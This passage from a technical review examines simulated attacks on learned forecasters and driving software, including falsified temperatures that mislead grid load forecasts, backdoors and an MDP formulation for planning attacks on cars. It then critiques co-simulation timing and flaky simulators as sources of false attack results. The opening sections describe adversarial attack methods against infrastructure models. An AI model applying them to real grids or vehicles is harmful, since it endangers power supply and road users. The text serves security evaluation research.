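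The simulations included two attacks that do not require access to the forecaster's internal parameters. In *learn and attack*, the attacker trains a substitute forecaster on historical data, computes false temperatures that mislead it, and feeds them to the real forecaster in the hope that it errs in the same way. In *gradient estimation*, the attacker queries the real forecaster twice for each temperature, with the value raised and then lowered by a small amount δ. The difference between the two forecasts, divided by 2δ, approximates the gradient. Both attacks compute the false temperatures by repeatedly taking small steps in the direction of the gradient's sign.

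Chen and colleagues trained three types of neural network to forecast electricity load, using Swiss data from 2015 to 2017. On clean data, the forecasts were off by 1.5% to 1.7% on average. False temperatures within 4°F of the true forecast raised the average error to between 9% and 13%. The gradient estimation attack increased the error more than the learn and attack method did on all three networks. Even a change of 1°F shifted some hourly forecasts by more than 500 megawatts, on a grid whose load was usually between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts.

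They then scheduled seven simulated generators, with a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts, according to the false forecasts. Over ten weeks in which temperatures were falsified by up to 4°F to lower the forecasts, the operator had to shed load on 27% of days under learn and attack and on 31% under gradient estimation. The running generators could not raise their output fast enough to follow the load on 90% and 86% of days, respectively. In one example, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500-megawatt generator off, and the midday load then exceeded the capacity of the others. Raising the forecasts increased costs instead, on some days by the equivalent of four to five hours of normal operation, at about $72,000 an hour.

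These results are better evidence of harm than any forecast error, but they probably overstate the harm. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the same schedule failed with forecasts from unaltered temperatures, so it is unclear how many of the failures the attack caused. With only seven generators, one wrong decision removes a large share of the supply, and the simulated operator cannot start another generator once the day has begun. The substitute forecaster was also trained on the same data as the real one, and Chen and colleagues note that other data could weaken the attack. They did not run a detector, but they limited the size of the changes and observed that the altered temperatures still looked similar to the originals. They released their code, so another team can change any of these conditions and rerun the simulation.

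A very small margin can determine how much harm a given error causes. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) attacked the load forecasts that an operator uses to restore a grid after a blackout. They divided a standard test grid into four microgrids, small sections that can run on their own. They used the false forecasts to plan a staged restoration of each microgrid, then checked whether the plan would work under the true loads. Three of the four microgrids failed at some stage. In the worst case, changing four entries in the weather data left 81% of the demand without power.

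In that same microgrid, the forecast was wrong by 21 kilowatts in the first stage, and the generators made up the difference. In the second stage, the forecast was wrong by 22 kilowatts out of 2,844, and the plan failed. The generators that balance the microgrid could set their output freely in the first stage, but in the second the model limited how much they could change it from its previous level.

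A larger forecast error can do less harm than a smaller one. Kortmann and Cramer simulated factories that schedule production for the hours when electricity is forecast to be cheap. One attack made the price forecast as wrong as possible, and the other tried to invert the day's price curve so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first attack caused two to three times the forecast error of the second but cost the factories less.

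This follows from the simplest version of their model, in which the factory chooses its power use p_t in each hour t to minimise the expected cost Σ P_t · p_t, where P_t is the forecast price. The factory must use a fixed total amount of power over the day. If an attack raises every price by the same amount c, the expected cost of every schedule rises by c times that total, so the cheapest schedule stays the cheapest and the factory does not change its plan. The first attack mostly shifted the whole curve in this way, whereas the second changed how the hours ranked by price. Both attacks had little effect when the changes were small. At the largest changes that Kortmann and Cramer thought a person might overlook, four simulated electrolysis plants kept more than 90% of their savings.

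*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared several backdoor attacks on three grid-operation tasks and four test grids. The paper's own attack, designed around the operator's decisions, caused greater losses than one designed only to control the forecast, even where it distorted the forecast less.

### Attacks on a sequence of decisions

In all these simulations, a false forecast feeds into a plan, and the researchers count the damage. A self-driving car makes a new decision every moment, and an attacker can keep interfering. Choi and colleagues propose a way to calculate the best attack in this situation. They assume that the attacker knows the car's possible states and the actions that connect them but has only limited knowledge of the learned models. In each state s, the attacker picks an action a and succeeds in forcing it with a known probability α. Otherwise, the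 car behaves as it normally would. The probability that the car enters state s′ next is therefore

α · [1 if a leads to s′, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) · (the normal probability of moving from s to s′)

This turns the attack into a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of step-by-step choices with uncertain results. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target state, such as a stopped car, and 0 otherwise. Later rewards are discounted, so the best policy reaches the target quickly. Existing methods can solve the problem exactly and give the best action for each state.

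An attacker's best move depends on the states that follow it. In an invented example, an attacker wants to stop a car that is keeping its lane, and a failed attempt leaves the car in its current state. The attacker can trick the car into parking with a probability of 0.6 per attempt or into slowing down with a probability of 0.5. The attacker can then stop a parking car with a probability of 0.2 per attempt and a slowing car with a probability of 0.8. Slowing the car first is the better route, even though that first step is less likely to succeed, because it takes an average of 1/0.5 + 1/0.8 = 3.25 attempts to stop the car, compared with 1/0.6 + 1/0.2, or about 6.7, through parking.

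Choi and colleagues discuss a similar choice, but they write that the attacker favours the route with the smaller α. This must be a slip, because α is the attacker's chance of success.

They report no measurements. They describe three configurations of the car that differ in its normal behaviour and the attacker's chances of success, and promise to release software with the solved policies after publication. The framework is therefore a method for planning attacks, and its results depend entirely on the probabilities that a user supplies. Measuring those probabilities would require attacking real perception models many times in each state, which could be done on a testbed.

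Choi and colleagues also point out that a failed attack can make the car take an action that is neither its normal one nor the one the attacker wanted. They leave this case out of their model. They also assume that the chance of success is fixed for each state, although an attacker who can see the camera image first could wait for a moment when the learned component is easy to fool.

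## Joining simulators without distorting the result

In the simulated attacks on forecasts, researchers counted the damage but did not let it change what the meters reported next. Simulating that feedback usually takes at least three programs. A plant simulator such as GridLAB-D calculates voltages and loads, a network simulator delays or loses the messages between the meters and the control room, and the learned component turns whatever arrives into a forecast or an action. These programs come from different fields and treat time differently. A grid simulator may solve its equations once every simulated minute, while a network simulator jumps from one packet to the next, often microseconds apart. A neural network has no clock and produces an output whenever another program calls it.

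In *Co-simulation*, a survey of the field, Gomes, Thule and colleagues (2017) consider it impractical to rewrite everything in one modelling language instead of joining existing simulators, because no single language and solution method suits every domain. Joining simulators also lets a supplier contribute a working model without revealing its contents. But it adds a source of error. Even when each simulator is correct by itself, the way they exchange values can make the simulated plant oscillate or fail, which can look like a successful attack in a security experiment.

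Researchers also had little experience combining many simulators when Gomes and colleagues wrote their survey. The average application in the survey joined only two, so a testbed with a plant, a network and a learned component was larger than usual.

### What the coordinator does

Simulators that run together need a coordinator, which Gomes and colleagues call an orchestrator. It advances time, passes values between the simulators and orders events, and each of these tasks can fail in a different way.

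The coordinator advances time by setting how far every simulator may run before the next exchange. The interval between exchanges is the *exchange step*, H. Within it, each simulator runs alone in smaller internal steps. If H is 60 seconds and the plant's solver uses one-second steps, the solver takes 60 steps before it receives new data about the controller.

A plant simulator that takes 60 steps between data exchanges still needs an input for each step. Coordinators usually hold the last delivered value, although some extend its recent trend instead. Either way, the input is a guess, and any error in it affects the plant's output, passes to the other simulators, and can return larger. A held input also jumps at every exchange. A solver for smooth equations cannot distinguish such a jump from a very steep change, so it may waste a lot of computing time on ever smaller steps before it gets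 past the jump.

When several events happen at the same simulated time, the order in which the coordinator handles them can change the result. Suppose a breaker opens just as a downstream meter takes its reading. The meter reports zero if the coordinator handles the breaker first, and a normal load if it handles the reading first. The coordinator therefore needs a fixed rule for ordering simultaneous events, unless its designers can prove that every order leads to the same result, which is hard when the simulators are black boxes.

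A coordinator can also detect an event too late. Gomes and colleagues use the example of a thermostat that should switch the heating on when a room cools to 19 degrees. If the coordinator checks the temperature only when the simulators exchange data, the heating may come on almost a full exchange step late. A protective relay or anomaly detector in a security testbed can respond late for the same reason, which gives the simulated attacker time that a real one would not have.

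### Time and data in HLA, FMI and HELICS

Three technologies are often used to join simulators. HLA, which Vanderbilt's earlier testbed SURE used, and the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) are standards that many tools support. HELICS, the Hierarchical Engine for Large-scale Infrastructure Co-Simulation, is open-source software from US national laboratories.

| | HLA | FMI | HELICS |
|---|---|---|---|
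| Form | A standard for connecting running simulators | A standard for packaging models as files | A software library and hub |
| Advancing time | Simulators request a time and wait for a grant | The importing program tells each model to take a step | Simulators request a time and wait for a grant |
| Sharing data | Objects and messages defined in a shared object model | Inputs and outputs listed in an XML file | Published values and addressed messages |
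| Left to the team | Time steps, minimum delays and the content of the data | The coordination algorithm | Time steps, connections and whether to repeat an exchange |

In HLA, each simulator is a *federate*, and a program called the runtime infrastructure coordinates the federation. *A Discussion of Time Management Concepts and Time Constraint Equations* (Dexter and Crues, 2025) explains how the NASA teams that simulate spacecraft use HLA. A federate that has finished its step requests permission to advance to the next time and waits. If it is *time-regulating*, the others cannot advance until it has made its request. If it is *time-constrained*, it cannot advance until the request is granted. Simulators in a closed loop generally have to be both, because each supplies data to the others and needs theirs.

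Every regulating federate also has a *lookahead*, the minimum interval between its current time and the timestamp on anything it sends. The lookahead lets other federates run safely up to the earliest timestamp a new message could have, but it delays the data. With a lookahead of 0.025 seconds, a controller cannot affect the plant in less than 0.025 seconds.

Mixed step sizes make the timing harder to follow. Dexter and Crues start with two federates that step every 15,625 and 31,250 microseconds, so both reach a common boundary every 31,250 microseconds. Adding a third that steps every 25,000 microseconds raises the interval at which all three meet to 125,000 microseconds, the least common multiple, even though its step is shorter than the longer of the first two. They advise developers to avoid such combinations where possible and to check the timing rules automatically at startup, for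 example that no lookahead exceeds its federate's time step.

In the abstract of the accompanying paper, Crues and Dexter write that time management is probably among the least understood and least used of HLA's services. Using HLA therefore does not guarantee that a testbed's runs are orderly. Without time management, a message takes effect whenever it arrives, which can depend on how busy the computers are. IEEE (2025) specifies the format and syntax of HLA's object model but not its content, so two federates can exchange a valid number that one team means in kilowatts and the other in megawatts.

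FMI works with exported models rather than simulations that are already running. A supplier exports a model as a Functional Mock-up Unit, a ZIP file that contains compiled or source code and an XML list of the model's variables. According to the Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification*, more than 230 tools support the format. A unit exported for co-simulation usually includes its own solver. The importing program sets the unit's inputs, advances it by one step and reads its outputs.

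FMI 3.0 represents time as a pair of numbers, so that events at the same instant can be ordered. If a breaker opens at 2.1 seconds, the state before the event has the time (2.1, 0) and the state after it has the time (2.1, 1). Gomes and colleagues had found both HLA and FMI limited when a simulation mixes continuous processes with sudden events. The pair of numbers addresses part of this problem. FMI 3.0 also introduced clocks, which control when parts of different units run.

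However, as Hansen, Gomes and Kazemi (2023) point out, the standard does not specify how to synchronise the units. Each tool vendor writes its own synchronisation algorithm. Two tools that follow the standard can therefore run the same imported units in different orders.

HELICS is aimed more directly at infrastructure. Hardy, Palmintier and colleagues (2024), in *HELICS*, describe using it to join simulators of electricity, natural gas, transport and communications. According to slides from NREL, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, each tool gets a thin software interface, and a hub handles the timing and the data. NREL says HELICS can join from two to more than ten million federates, the individual simulations that run together.

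A HELICS federate requests a time much as an HLA federate does, but HELICS can grant an earlier time if new data arrives first. HELICS also separates values, such as a voltage that any simulator may read, from messages, which have a sender and a recipient. Messages are useful for attack experiments because a network simulator can intercept them, delay or drop some, and forward those it does not drop.

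### One plant, two exchange orders

A very small example shows how much the exchange order can matter. The plant has one state, x, which could be the deviation of a tank's level from its target. The controller sets the rate of change, u, to push x back to zero:

dx/dt = u, with u = −kx

The positive constant k sets how strongly the controller reacts. In continuous time, the solution is x(t) = x(0)·e^(−kt), which shrinks towards zero for every positive k, so the true system is always stable.

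Now put the plant and the controller in separate simulators that exchange values every H seconds, and let the plant hold its input constant in between. If the controller runs first, it reads the current x(n) and sends u = −k·x(n), and the plant then applies this for H seconds:

x(n+1) = x(n) − kH·x(n) = (1 − kH)·x(n)

The result shrinks only if 1 − kH lies between −1 and 1, so kH must be below 2.

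If the two simulators run in parallel, neither sees what the other computes during the current step. The plant uses the last command it received, which the controller calculated from the state one step earlier:

x(n+1) = x(n) − kH·x(n−1)

To find when x shrinks, we can try a solution in which x is multiplied by the same factor z at every step. Substituting x(n) = zⁿ gives z² − z + kH = 0. When kH is above ¼, the two solutions for z are complex, so x oscillates. They have the same size and their product is kH, so each has size √(kH), and the oscillation dies out only if kH is below 1. When kH is ¼ or less, both solutions are real and lie between 0 and 1, so x shrinks without oscillating.

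The table shows both versions at kH = 1.5, starting from x = 1. In the parallel version, the first command is based on the starting value.

| Step | True system | Controller first | In parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.223 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.25 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 0.011 | −0.125 | −1.25 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.063 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.001 | −0.031 | 3.625 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 9.625 |

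The oscillation in the parallel version grows by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22, per step on average. The two simulated versions differ only in the order in which the programs run. The controller-first version settles, but it is also inaccurate because it overshoots zero at every step, which the true system never does.

Numerical analysts call the parallel scheme *Jacobi* and the sequential one *Gauss-Seidel*. A federation can end up with the parallel scheme without anyone choosing it. If two HLA federates each have a lookahead equal to their time step, the controller's response to x(n) reaches the plant one step later, which gives the parallel equation.

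For larger linear systems, Gomes and colleagues describe the same test with matrices. A matrix turns the state at one exchange step into the state at the next, and the simulation is stable if the matrix's *spectral radius*, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. They apply the test to two masses joined by a spring and a damper. With an exchange step of 0.001, the spectral radius is 0.9992, so the simulation is just stable. Raising a damping constant to six million increases the spectral radius to about 76, which makes the simulation unstable. Even a very short exchange step can therefore be too long when the parts react to each other very strongly.

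The most reliable remedy is to repeat each exchange step until the simulators' values agree. This usually makes the simulation more stable and accurate, but it takes much more computing and requires simulators that can return to an earlier state. Gomes and colleagues note a problem for industry, where the models are often black boxes. Repetition would be the safest choice because nobody can analyse the models' stability from outside, but many of them cannot return to an earlier state or take too long to run again.

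### Telling an attack from a coupling error

The coupling can also produce a false attack result even when the simulation looks normal without an attack. In the parallel version with kH = 0.9, an attacker who inflates every sensor reading by 20% makes the controller react as if k were 20% larger, which raises the effective kH to 1.08. The table gives the factor by which the oscillation changes at each step.

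| | Exchange step H | Half the exchange step |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.95 (dies out) | 0.67 (dies out) |
| Readings inflated by 20% | 1.04 (grows) | 0.73 (dies out) |

A researcher who ran only the left column would conclude that a 20% change to a sensor destabilises the plant. In the true system, the same attack makes x return to zero faster. The clean run would not reveal this error, even if repeated at half the step. Repeating the clean run is still necessary because it catches errors like the one at kH = 1.5, but the attacked run also needs to be repeated at half the step. An attack effect is credible only if it is about the same size in both columns.

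The researcher should halve only the coordinator's exchange step. Many real controllers act at fixed intervals, and a load forecaster that works hourly should still receive hourly data in the test. If the researcher halves that interval too, the forecaster gets inputs unlike those it was trained on, and the test compares two different systems. Likewise, if a real controller needs a full second to respond, the simulation should keep that one-second delay when the exchange step gets smaller.

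Halving the exchange step tests only the coupling. Each simulator also has a solver with its own *tolerance*, the error allowed before the solver reduces its internal step. A separate run with tighter tolerances shows whether that error matters. Gomes and colleagues describe another check that takes little computation and is based on conservation laws. The energy leaving one simulator should equal the energy entering the next, so a growing difference indicates a coupling error. This check may not require any simulator to go back a step.

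None of these checks works perfectly when breakers open or controllers switch modes. In a smooth system, a small delay usually causes a small error, but a breaker that opens slightly late can change the rest of the run. The result may then jump around as the step size shrinks instead of settling on a value. It is better to try several step sizes and report the range of the system-level result, such as the megawatts shed. If the simulation also includes random events, each step size needs repeated runs.

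Someone who wants to reproduce the result needs to know how the team coupled the simulators. The record should contain at least:

- the exchange step, each simulator's internal step, and any lookahead;
- the order in which the simulators ran, and the rule for events at the same instant;
- how each simulator filled in its inputs between exchanges, and their starting values;
- each solver's name, version and tolerance;
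- the results with and without the attack, at the original exchange step and at half of it.

Most of these are single numbers or short settings that a testbed could save automatically. They take far less space than the simulated data, so there is little reason to leave them out.

Gomes and colleagues distinguish accuracy, which means that the simulator solves its equations correctly, from validity, which means that the equations describe the real system. A simulation can be accurate without being valid. Smaller time steps can improve only accuracy, and testing validity requires measurements from a physical system.

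### A grid and its network in one package

*NATIG* (2025), a flyer from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), describes a working testbed of this kind. NATIG, the Network Attack Testbed In power Grid, uses HELICS to coordinate GridLAB-D, which simulates the grid, with the open-source simulator ns-3, which simulates the communication network. PNNL has released the testbed as open source, and it comes with grid and network models, datasets and configurations for attack scenarios.

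The software runs in *containers*, which package a program with the libraries it needs. This avoids dependency problems like TeSER's. But containers don't keep the experimental settings the same, so two teams can run identical containers with different exchange steps and get different results.

NATIG provides the plant, the network and the coordinator, so a researcher could test a load forecaster by adding it as another HELICS federate. The forecaster would read meter data sent through ns-3, and a simulated operator would act on its forecasts in GridLAB-D. The Vanderbilt team did not complete this closed loop in TeSER.

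The flyer gives no measurements of how closely NATIG matches a real grid or how its results change with the exchange step. The exchange step is especially important for attacks that delay messages. Suppose the grid simulator exchanges values once a second and an attacker in ns-3 delays a command by 200 milliseconds. The attack has no effect if the command arrives before the next exchange, but if the command just misses that exchange, the grid receives it a full second late. The exchange step therefore has to be much shorter than the delays under study, or the results will reflect the coordinator's schedule rather than the attack.

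HLA federations can include a network simulator too. *Integrating a Network Simulator with the High Level Architecture* (Roth, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents a reusable layer of code for this purpose, which sits between the runtime infrastructure and each simulator's own code. A team can use it to test how a system behaves when its network is unreliable. But Roth, Lemieux and Burns write in *The UCEF Approach to Tool Integration for HLA Co-Simulations* that adding a new simulator still takes significant expertise, even with standards such as HLA, which is why NIST released a software platform to help.

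### Linking federations across organisations

A single federation works best when one organisation runs everything. In an experiment on a national grid, however, the utility may own the grid model, a telecoms company the network model and a university the attack code. *Integrating Multiple HLA Federations for Effective Simulation-Based Evaluations of CPS* (Roth, Guo and colleagues, 2022), by researchers from NIST and Vanderbilt, explains why such a group might prefer to link several federations.

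The abstract included in Volgyesi and Neema's January 2023 progress report gives several reasons for using separate federations, one of which is the need to hide information from some participants. Simulators in a single federation share an object model, and a participant may be able to subscribe to more data than its part of the experiment requires. With separate federations, the utility could keep household meter readings in its own federation and pass on only each district's total load.

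IT policies also differ between organisations, and a policy that bars outsiders from connecting to internal simulators may still allow a single controlled link. Teams may also link federations because several experiments need the same scarce equipment or computing power, or because they want to reuse a finished federation as a service for others. Splitting a large simulation can make it run faster and lets developers group simulators by model type or purpose. The researchers demonstrated ways of linking federations with NIST's Universal CPS Environment for Federation (UCEF), but the abstract reports no measurements of speed or of how well the information stayed hidden.

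The coupling problem remains when federations are linked. If the plant is in one federation and the controller in another, every command has to cross the link, which may add another step of delay. In the worked example, one step of delay halved the range of kH in which the simulation was stable. The organisations therefore have to agree on the timing across the link as well as on the data.

Hiding information also makes the result harder to check. An outsider who sees only district totals cannot tell whether a sudden drop in load came from the attack, a solver error or a change the utility made to its model. The utility could keep its model private and still let others test the coupling if it disclosed its time steps and tolerances and agreed to rerun its part of the experiment at half the exchange step.

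## Running the same simulation twice

A team can record every coupling setting and still get a different result when it reruns an experiment, because even a single simulator may behave differently from one run to the next. Researchers have studied this in driving simulators by repeating identical scenarios with the same driving software. None of the experiments described here included an attacker, so applying their results to security tests requires an inference. It is a small step, though, because a chance crash is as easy to mistake for a successful attack as a chance power cut is.

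### Why game engines vary

Many driving simulators are built on game engines. CARLA, the open-source simulator that appears in most of these experiments, uses Unreal Engine. Game developers want smooth pictures and rarely need two runs to match. *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2022) reviews what can make the runs differ.

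A game engine repeats a loop of reading inputs, advancing the physics by a time step and drawing the scene. To keep up on slow computers, many engines set the next physics step to the time the last frame took. A busy computer therefore calculates the motion in different steps from an idle one and produces a different path. Fixing the step removes this difference, but the engine still divides its work among several processor cores, and the order in which they finish can change between runs. Other possible causes of variation include random numbers without a fixed *seed* (the starting value that determines the sequence), route-finding code that breaks ties at random, and memory errors, which matter mainly over thousands of hours of computing.

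Rounding, which is also often blamed for differences between runs, causes them only when something else changes the order of the arithmetic, such as parallel work on a graphics processor. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the last digit. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance and colleagues point out that the same program on the same hardware makes the same error every time if it adds in the same order.

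### How far the paths spread

Chance and colleagues then measured the variation in CARLA. They staged six scenarios at a T-junction, with cars, pedestrians or both, and with or without a collision. All followed preset waypoints, and the team fixed the physics step at 0.05 seconds. They ran each test 1,000 times and logged all positions every 0.1 seconds.

They calculated the standard deviation of each car's or pedestrian's position across the runs at each point in time. The largest was 59 centimetres, compared with a tolerance of 1 centimetre, which they considered precise enough to tell a collision from a near miss. In scenarios with only pedestrians, positions varied by less than a billionth of a millimetre.

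Most of the spread occurred after a collision involving a car or when the computer was busy. In one scenario, a car's path began to vary between runs as soon as it hit a pedestrian, and about five seconds later so did the path of a second, uninvolved car. When the team loaded the processors with unrelated work, even the cars that did not collide exceeded the tolerance once the load passed about 75%. When the team kept the load to 75% and discarded everything after a collision, the largest deviation was 0.98 centimetres, just within the tolerance.

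The team also tried several remedies. Unreal Engine's own options for more deterministic behaviour made no significant difference in an earlier trial. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the spread under heavy load but did not eliminate it, and tying the simulator to one processor core reduced it by only 2%.

Chance and colleagues turned their procedure into a general method. A team chooses a tolerance that suits its test, fixes the seeds and the physics step, and scripts scenarios with and without collisions. It then varies one suspected cause at a time and increases the number of runs tenfold until it is confident the largest deviation will stay within the tolerance. Finally, it restricts its experiments to the conditions that met the tolerance.

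The method is practical, but the standard deviation it relies on can hide rare failures. In an early trial of 1,000 runs, 997 agreed almost perfectly and three strayed by more than about 10 centimetres. If three runs are off by 10 centimetres at the same moment and the rest agree, the standard deviation is about 0.55 centimetres, which passes the 1-centimetre test. A team should therefore also report the largest distance of any single run from the average path.

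Many attacks compute their perturbations on a graphics processor while the simulation runs. This extra load, rather than the perturbation itself, may make the attacked runs vary more than the clean ones. A fair clean run would therefore compute the perturbation but not apply it. The effect of collisions is also a reason to count only the first crash in each run, because later crashes may depend on how the simulator handled the first.

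### Verdicts that change between runs

A difference of a few centimetres matters only if it changes a test's outcome. Amini, Naseri and Nejati checked how often this happens in CARLA and BeamNG, another driving simulator, in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023). They combined the two simulators with different driving software to make five setups. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four setups and 100 for the slowest, Transfuser. They ran every test ten times, with fixed seeds wherever the simulator allowed it.

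The table gives the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others.

| Setup | Keeping in lane | Distance from other vehicles | Distance from static objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several neural networks and a conventional controller) | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
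| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, empty single-lane road | 1% | – | – | – |

The last two rows use the same simulator and autopilot, but the first of the two adds traffic, obstacles and a junction. Flakiness therefore depends heavily on the scenario, and a simulator that gives consistent results on an empty road may be too inconsistent for testing an attack in traffic.

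When Amini and colleagues watched videos of ten runs each of 40 flaky tests, the runs more often looked like ordinary driving than like obvious glitches that researchers could discard. For example, a car that hit a cyclist in one run narrowly missed the cyclist in the next. In some tests, the car spun around or left the road for no apparent reason, but only one test showed something physically impossible (the streets disappeared).

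Amini and colleagues also measured the effect on automated searches for failures. They compared two versions of a simple search that generates random tests and keeps the one with the worst result. The first version ran each test once, and the second ran each test ten times and kept the worst run. The second found more failures in almost every case. With Pylot, it found 66 tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle, while the first found 19.

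Some of this gain comes from the second search using ten times as many simulations. The size of the gain is also doubtful for CARLA's built-in autopilot, where the ten-run search found 645 tests that violated the required distance from other vehicles and the one-run search found none. In the earlier experiment, only 66 of the 1,000 tests had verdicts on this requirement that changed between runs. If the tests were comparable, most of the 645 must have failed every time, so a single run should have found them. Either the two experiments differed or one of the tables contains an error.

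Rerunning every test takes a lot of computing time, so Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test was flaky. The classifiers' F1 scores, which penalize both missed flaky tests and false alarms, ranged from 82% to 96%. They trained each classifier for one simulator and one driving system, so a team with a new setup would first need many repeated runs of its own.

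### From 31.3% to 43.6%

In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran standard benchmark scenarios ten times each and counted the safety violations. They called a scenario potentially flaky if any count changed between runs, and found that 31.3% of the CARLA scenarios were. In their 2026 follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, the figure was 43.6%.

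This definition covers more than changes between pass and fail. If a car hits one vehicle in some runs and two in others, the scenario fails every time but still counts as flaky. The share of scenarios that switched between pass and fail may therefore be lower than either figure.

The rise does not show that CARLA got worse, because almost everything else changed too.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
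| CARLA version | 0.9.10.1 | 0.9.15 |
| Driving software | TransFuser++ | TransFuser++ v5 |
| Scenarios | 128 segments, about 5 minutes each to run | 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one hazardous event |
| Safety requirements | Eight | More, including keeping up with traffic |
| Flaky in CARLA | 40 of 128 | 96 of 220 |
| Flaky in MetaDrive | 0 of 200 | 3 of 1,000 |

Results for the added requirement to keep up with traffic varied the most between runs, which probably explains part of the rise. The number of collisions with other vehicles also varied in both years, with an average standard deviation across the flaky scenarios of 0.30 in 2025 and 0.32 in 2026. This is a problem for security researchers because many attacks on driving software aim to cause a collision.

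In one scenario from 2026, a neighbouring car cuts into the test car's lane. In some runs the neighbouring car accelerates first and causes a severe crash, and in others it stays behind and the test car recovers from a milder collision. Ten runs of this same scenario produced six different sets of violations. If an attacker blinded the test car's camera in this scenario, an evaluator could easily attribute the severe crash to the attack, even though it also happens without one.

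Osikowicz and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing two runs step by step and noting where they first differed. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three sets of sensor readings. They conclude that the main cause is how the simulator sets up a scenario. This is plausible, but the third set of readings comes a tenth of a second after the first, so the first few physics steps could also be responsible. They did not test their conclusion by repairing the setup and running the scenarios again.

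They also report that the similarity of two CARLA runs fell below 10% within 12 seconds. The measure multiplies the similarities of all the readings and driving commands so far, so a low value doesn't mean that the runs had almost nothing in common. At 20 steps a second, 12 seconds contain 480 readings and commands, and an average similarity of 99.5% is enough to bring the product down to about 9%.

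The second simulator, MetaDrive, is much simpler than CARLA and does not use CARLA's game engine. In 2025, its runs differed at first because it did not reset properly between scenarios. When Osikowicz and colleagues forced a full reset each time, all 200 scenarios repeated exactly. They tested no other remedy. They also recommend using the latest version of a simulator, but the latest CARLA release they named in 2026, 0.9.15, was still flaky.

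The 2026 results for MetaDrive are harder to explain. Finding three flaky scenarios in 1,000 is compatible with finding none in 200. But 71 of 1,500 scenarios now differed between runs, though this rarely affected the violations. At that rate, the chance of 200 scenarios all repeating exactly would be less than one in 10,000. Something other than luck must have changed, perhaps the resets or the sensitivity of the comparison. Most of the 71 diverged at the first or second reading, as they would after an incomplete reset.

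Other simulators have similar trouble. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control* (2026) reports that 30 identical runs gave different results even without simulated sensor noise. It attributes the differences to parts of the simulation exchanging messages without a common clock, and to a solver in the car's controller that did not always return the same answer.

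### How many runs a comparison needs

Software testers sometimes insert a deliberate fault to check whether a test detects it. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) warns that in a simulator like CARLA, it can be hard to tell whether the fault changed the outcome or the run would have diverged anyway. Security researchers face a similar problem when they simulate an attack, and they have to decide how many runs are enough to distinguish its effect from ordinary variation between runs.

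Suppose a car collides in 7 of 10 runs under attack and in 3 of 10 clean runs. This looks like a strong effect. Fisher's exact test asks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if the attack did nothing. There are 20 runs, of which 10 ended in a collision. If the attack has no effect, every way of choosing which 10 runs count as attacked is equally likely, and there are 184,756 ways. The number with seven or more collisions among the attacked runs is

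120² + 45² + 10² + 1² = 16,526

The same number have three or fewer, so the two-sided p-value is 33,052 / 184,756, or about 0.18. An attack that does nothing would produce a difference at least this large almost one time in five.

The same rates become much more convincing with more runs.

| Runs of each kind | Collisions under attack | Collisions without attack | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.18 |
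| 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 21 | 9 | 0.004 |

An attack that causes collisions 70% of the time will not always cause 21 in 30 runs, so a team planning an experiment should allow for chance variation. By standard approximations, about 30 runs with the attack and 30 without give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the collision rate from 30% to 70% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% takes about 100 of each.

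A set of runs with no failures can also be misleading. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the runs. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, this rate is about 3/n. Thirty runs without a crash are therefore compatible with a crash rate as high as about 10%. For ten runs, the approximation gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

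Osikowicz and colleagues advise teams to check a simulator with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. This is a sensible way to find out whether a simulator is flaky at all, but ten runs are too few to show that a particular scenario gives consistent results. A scenario that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing all ten. Some scenarios are also harder than others, so a team should not pool the 300 runs as if they were independent trials of one attack. It should first compare attacked and clean runs within each scenario.

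Shorter scenarios may reduce the number of runs needed. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) repeatedly cut parts out of a failing test and kept a shorter version only if it statistically reproduced the same failure. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they left out events that added random variation. A researcher could shorten an attacked scenario in the same way, but would also need to run the shortened version without the attack.

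### Three sources of variation

The variation discussed so far comes mainly from the simulator. If the trained model and the attack stay the same, repeated runs measure only this variation. A security result also depends on chance in model training and in the attacker's search.

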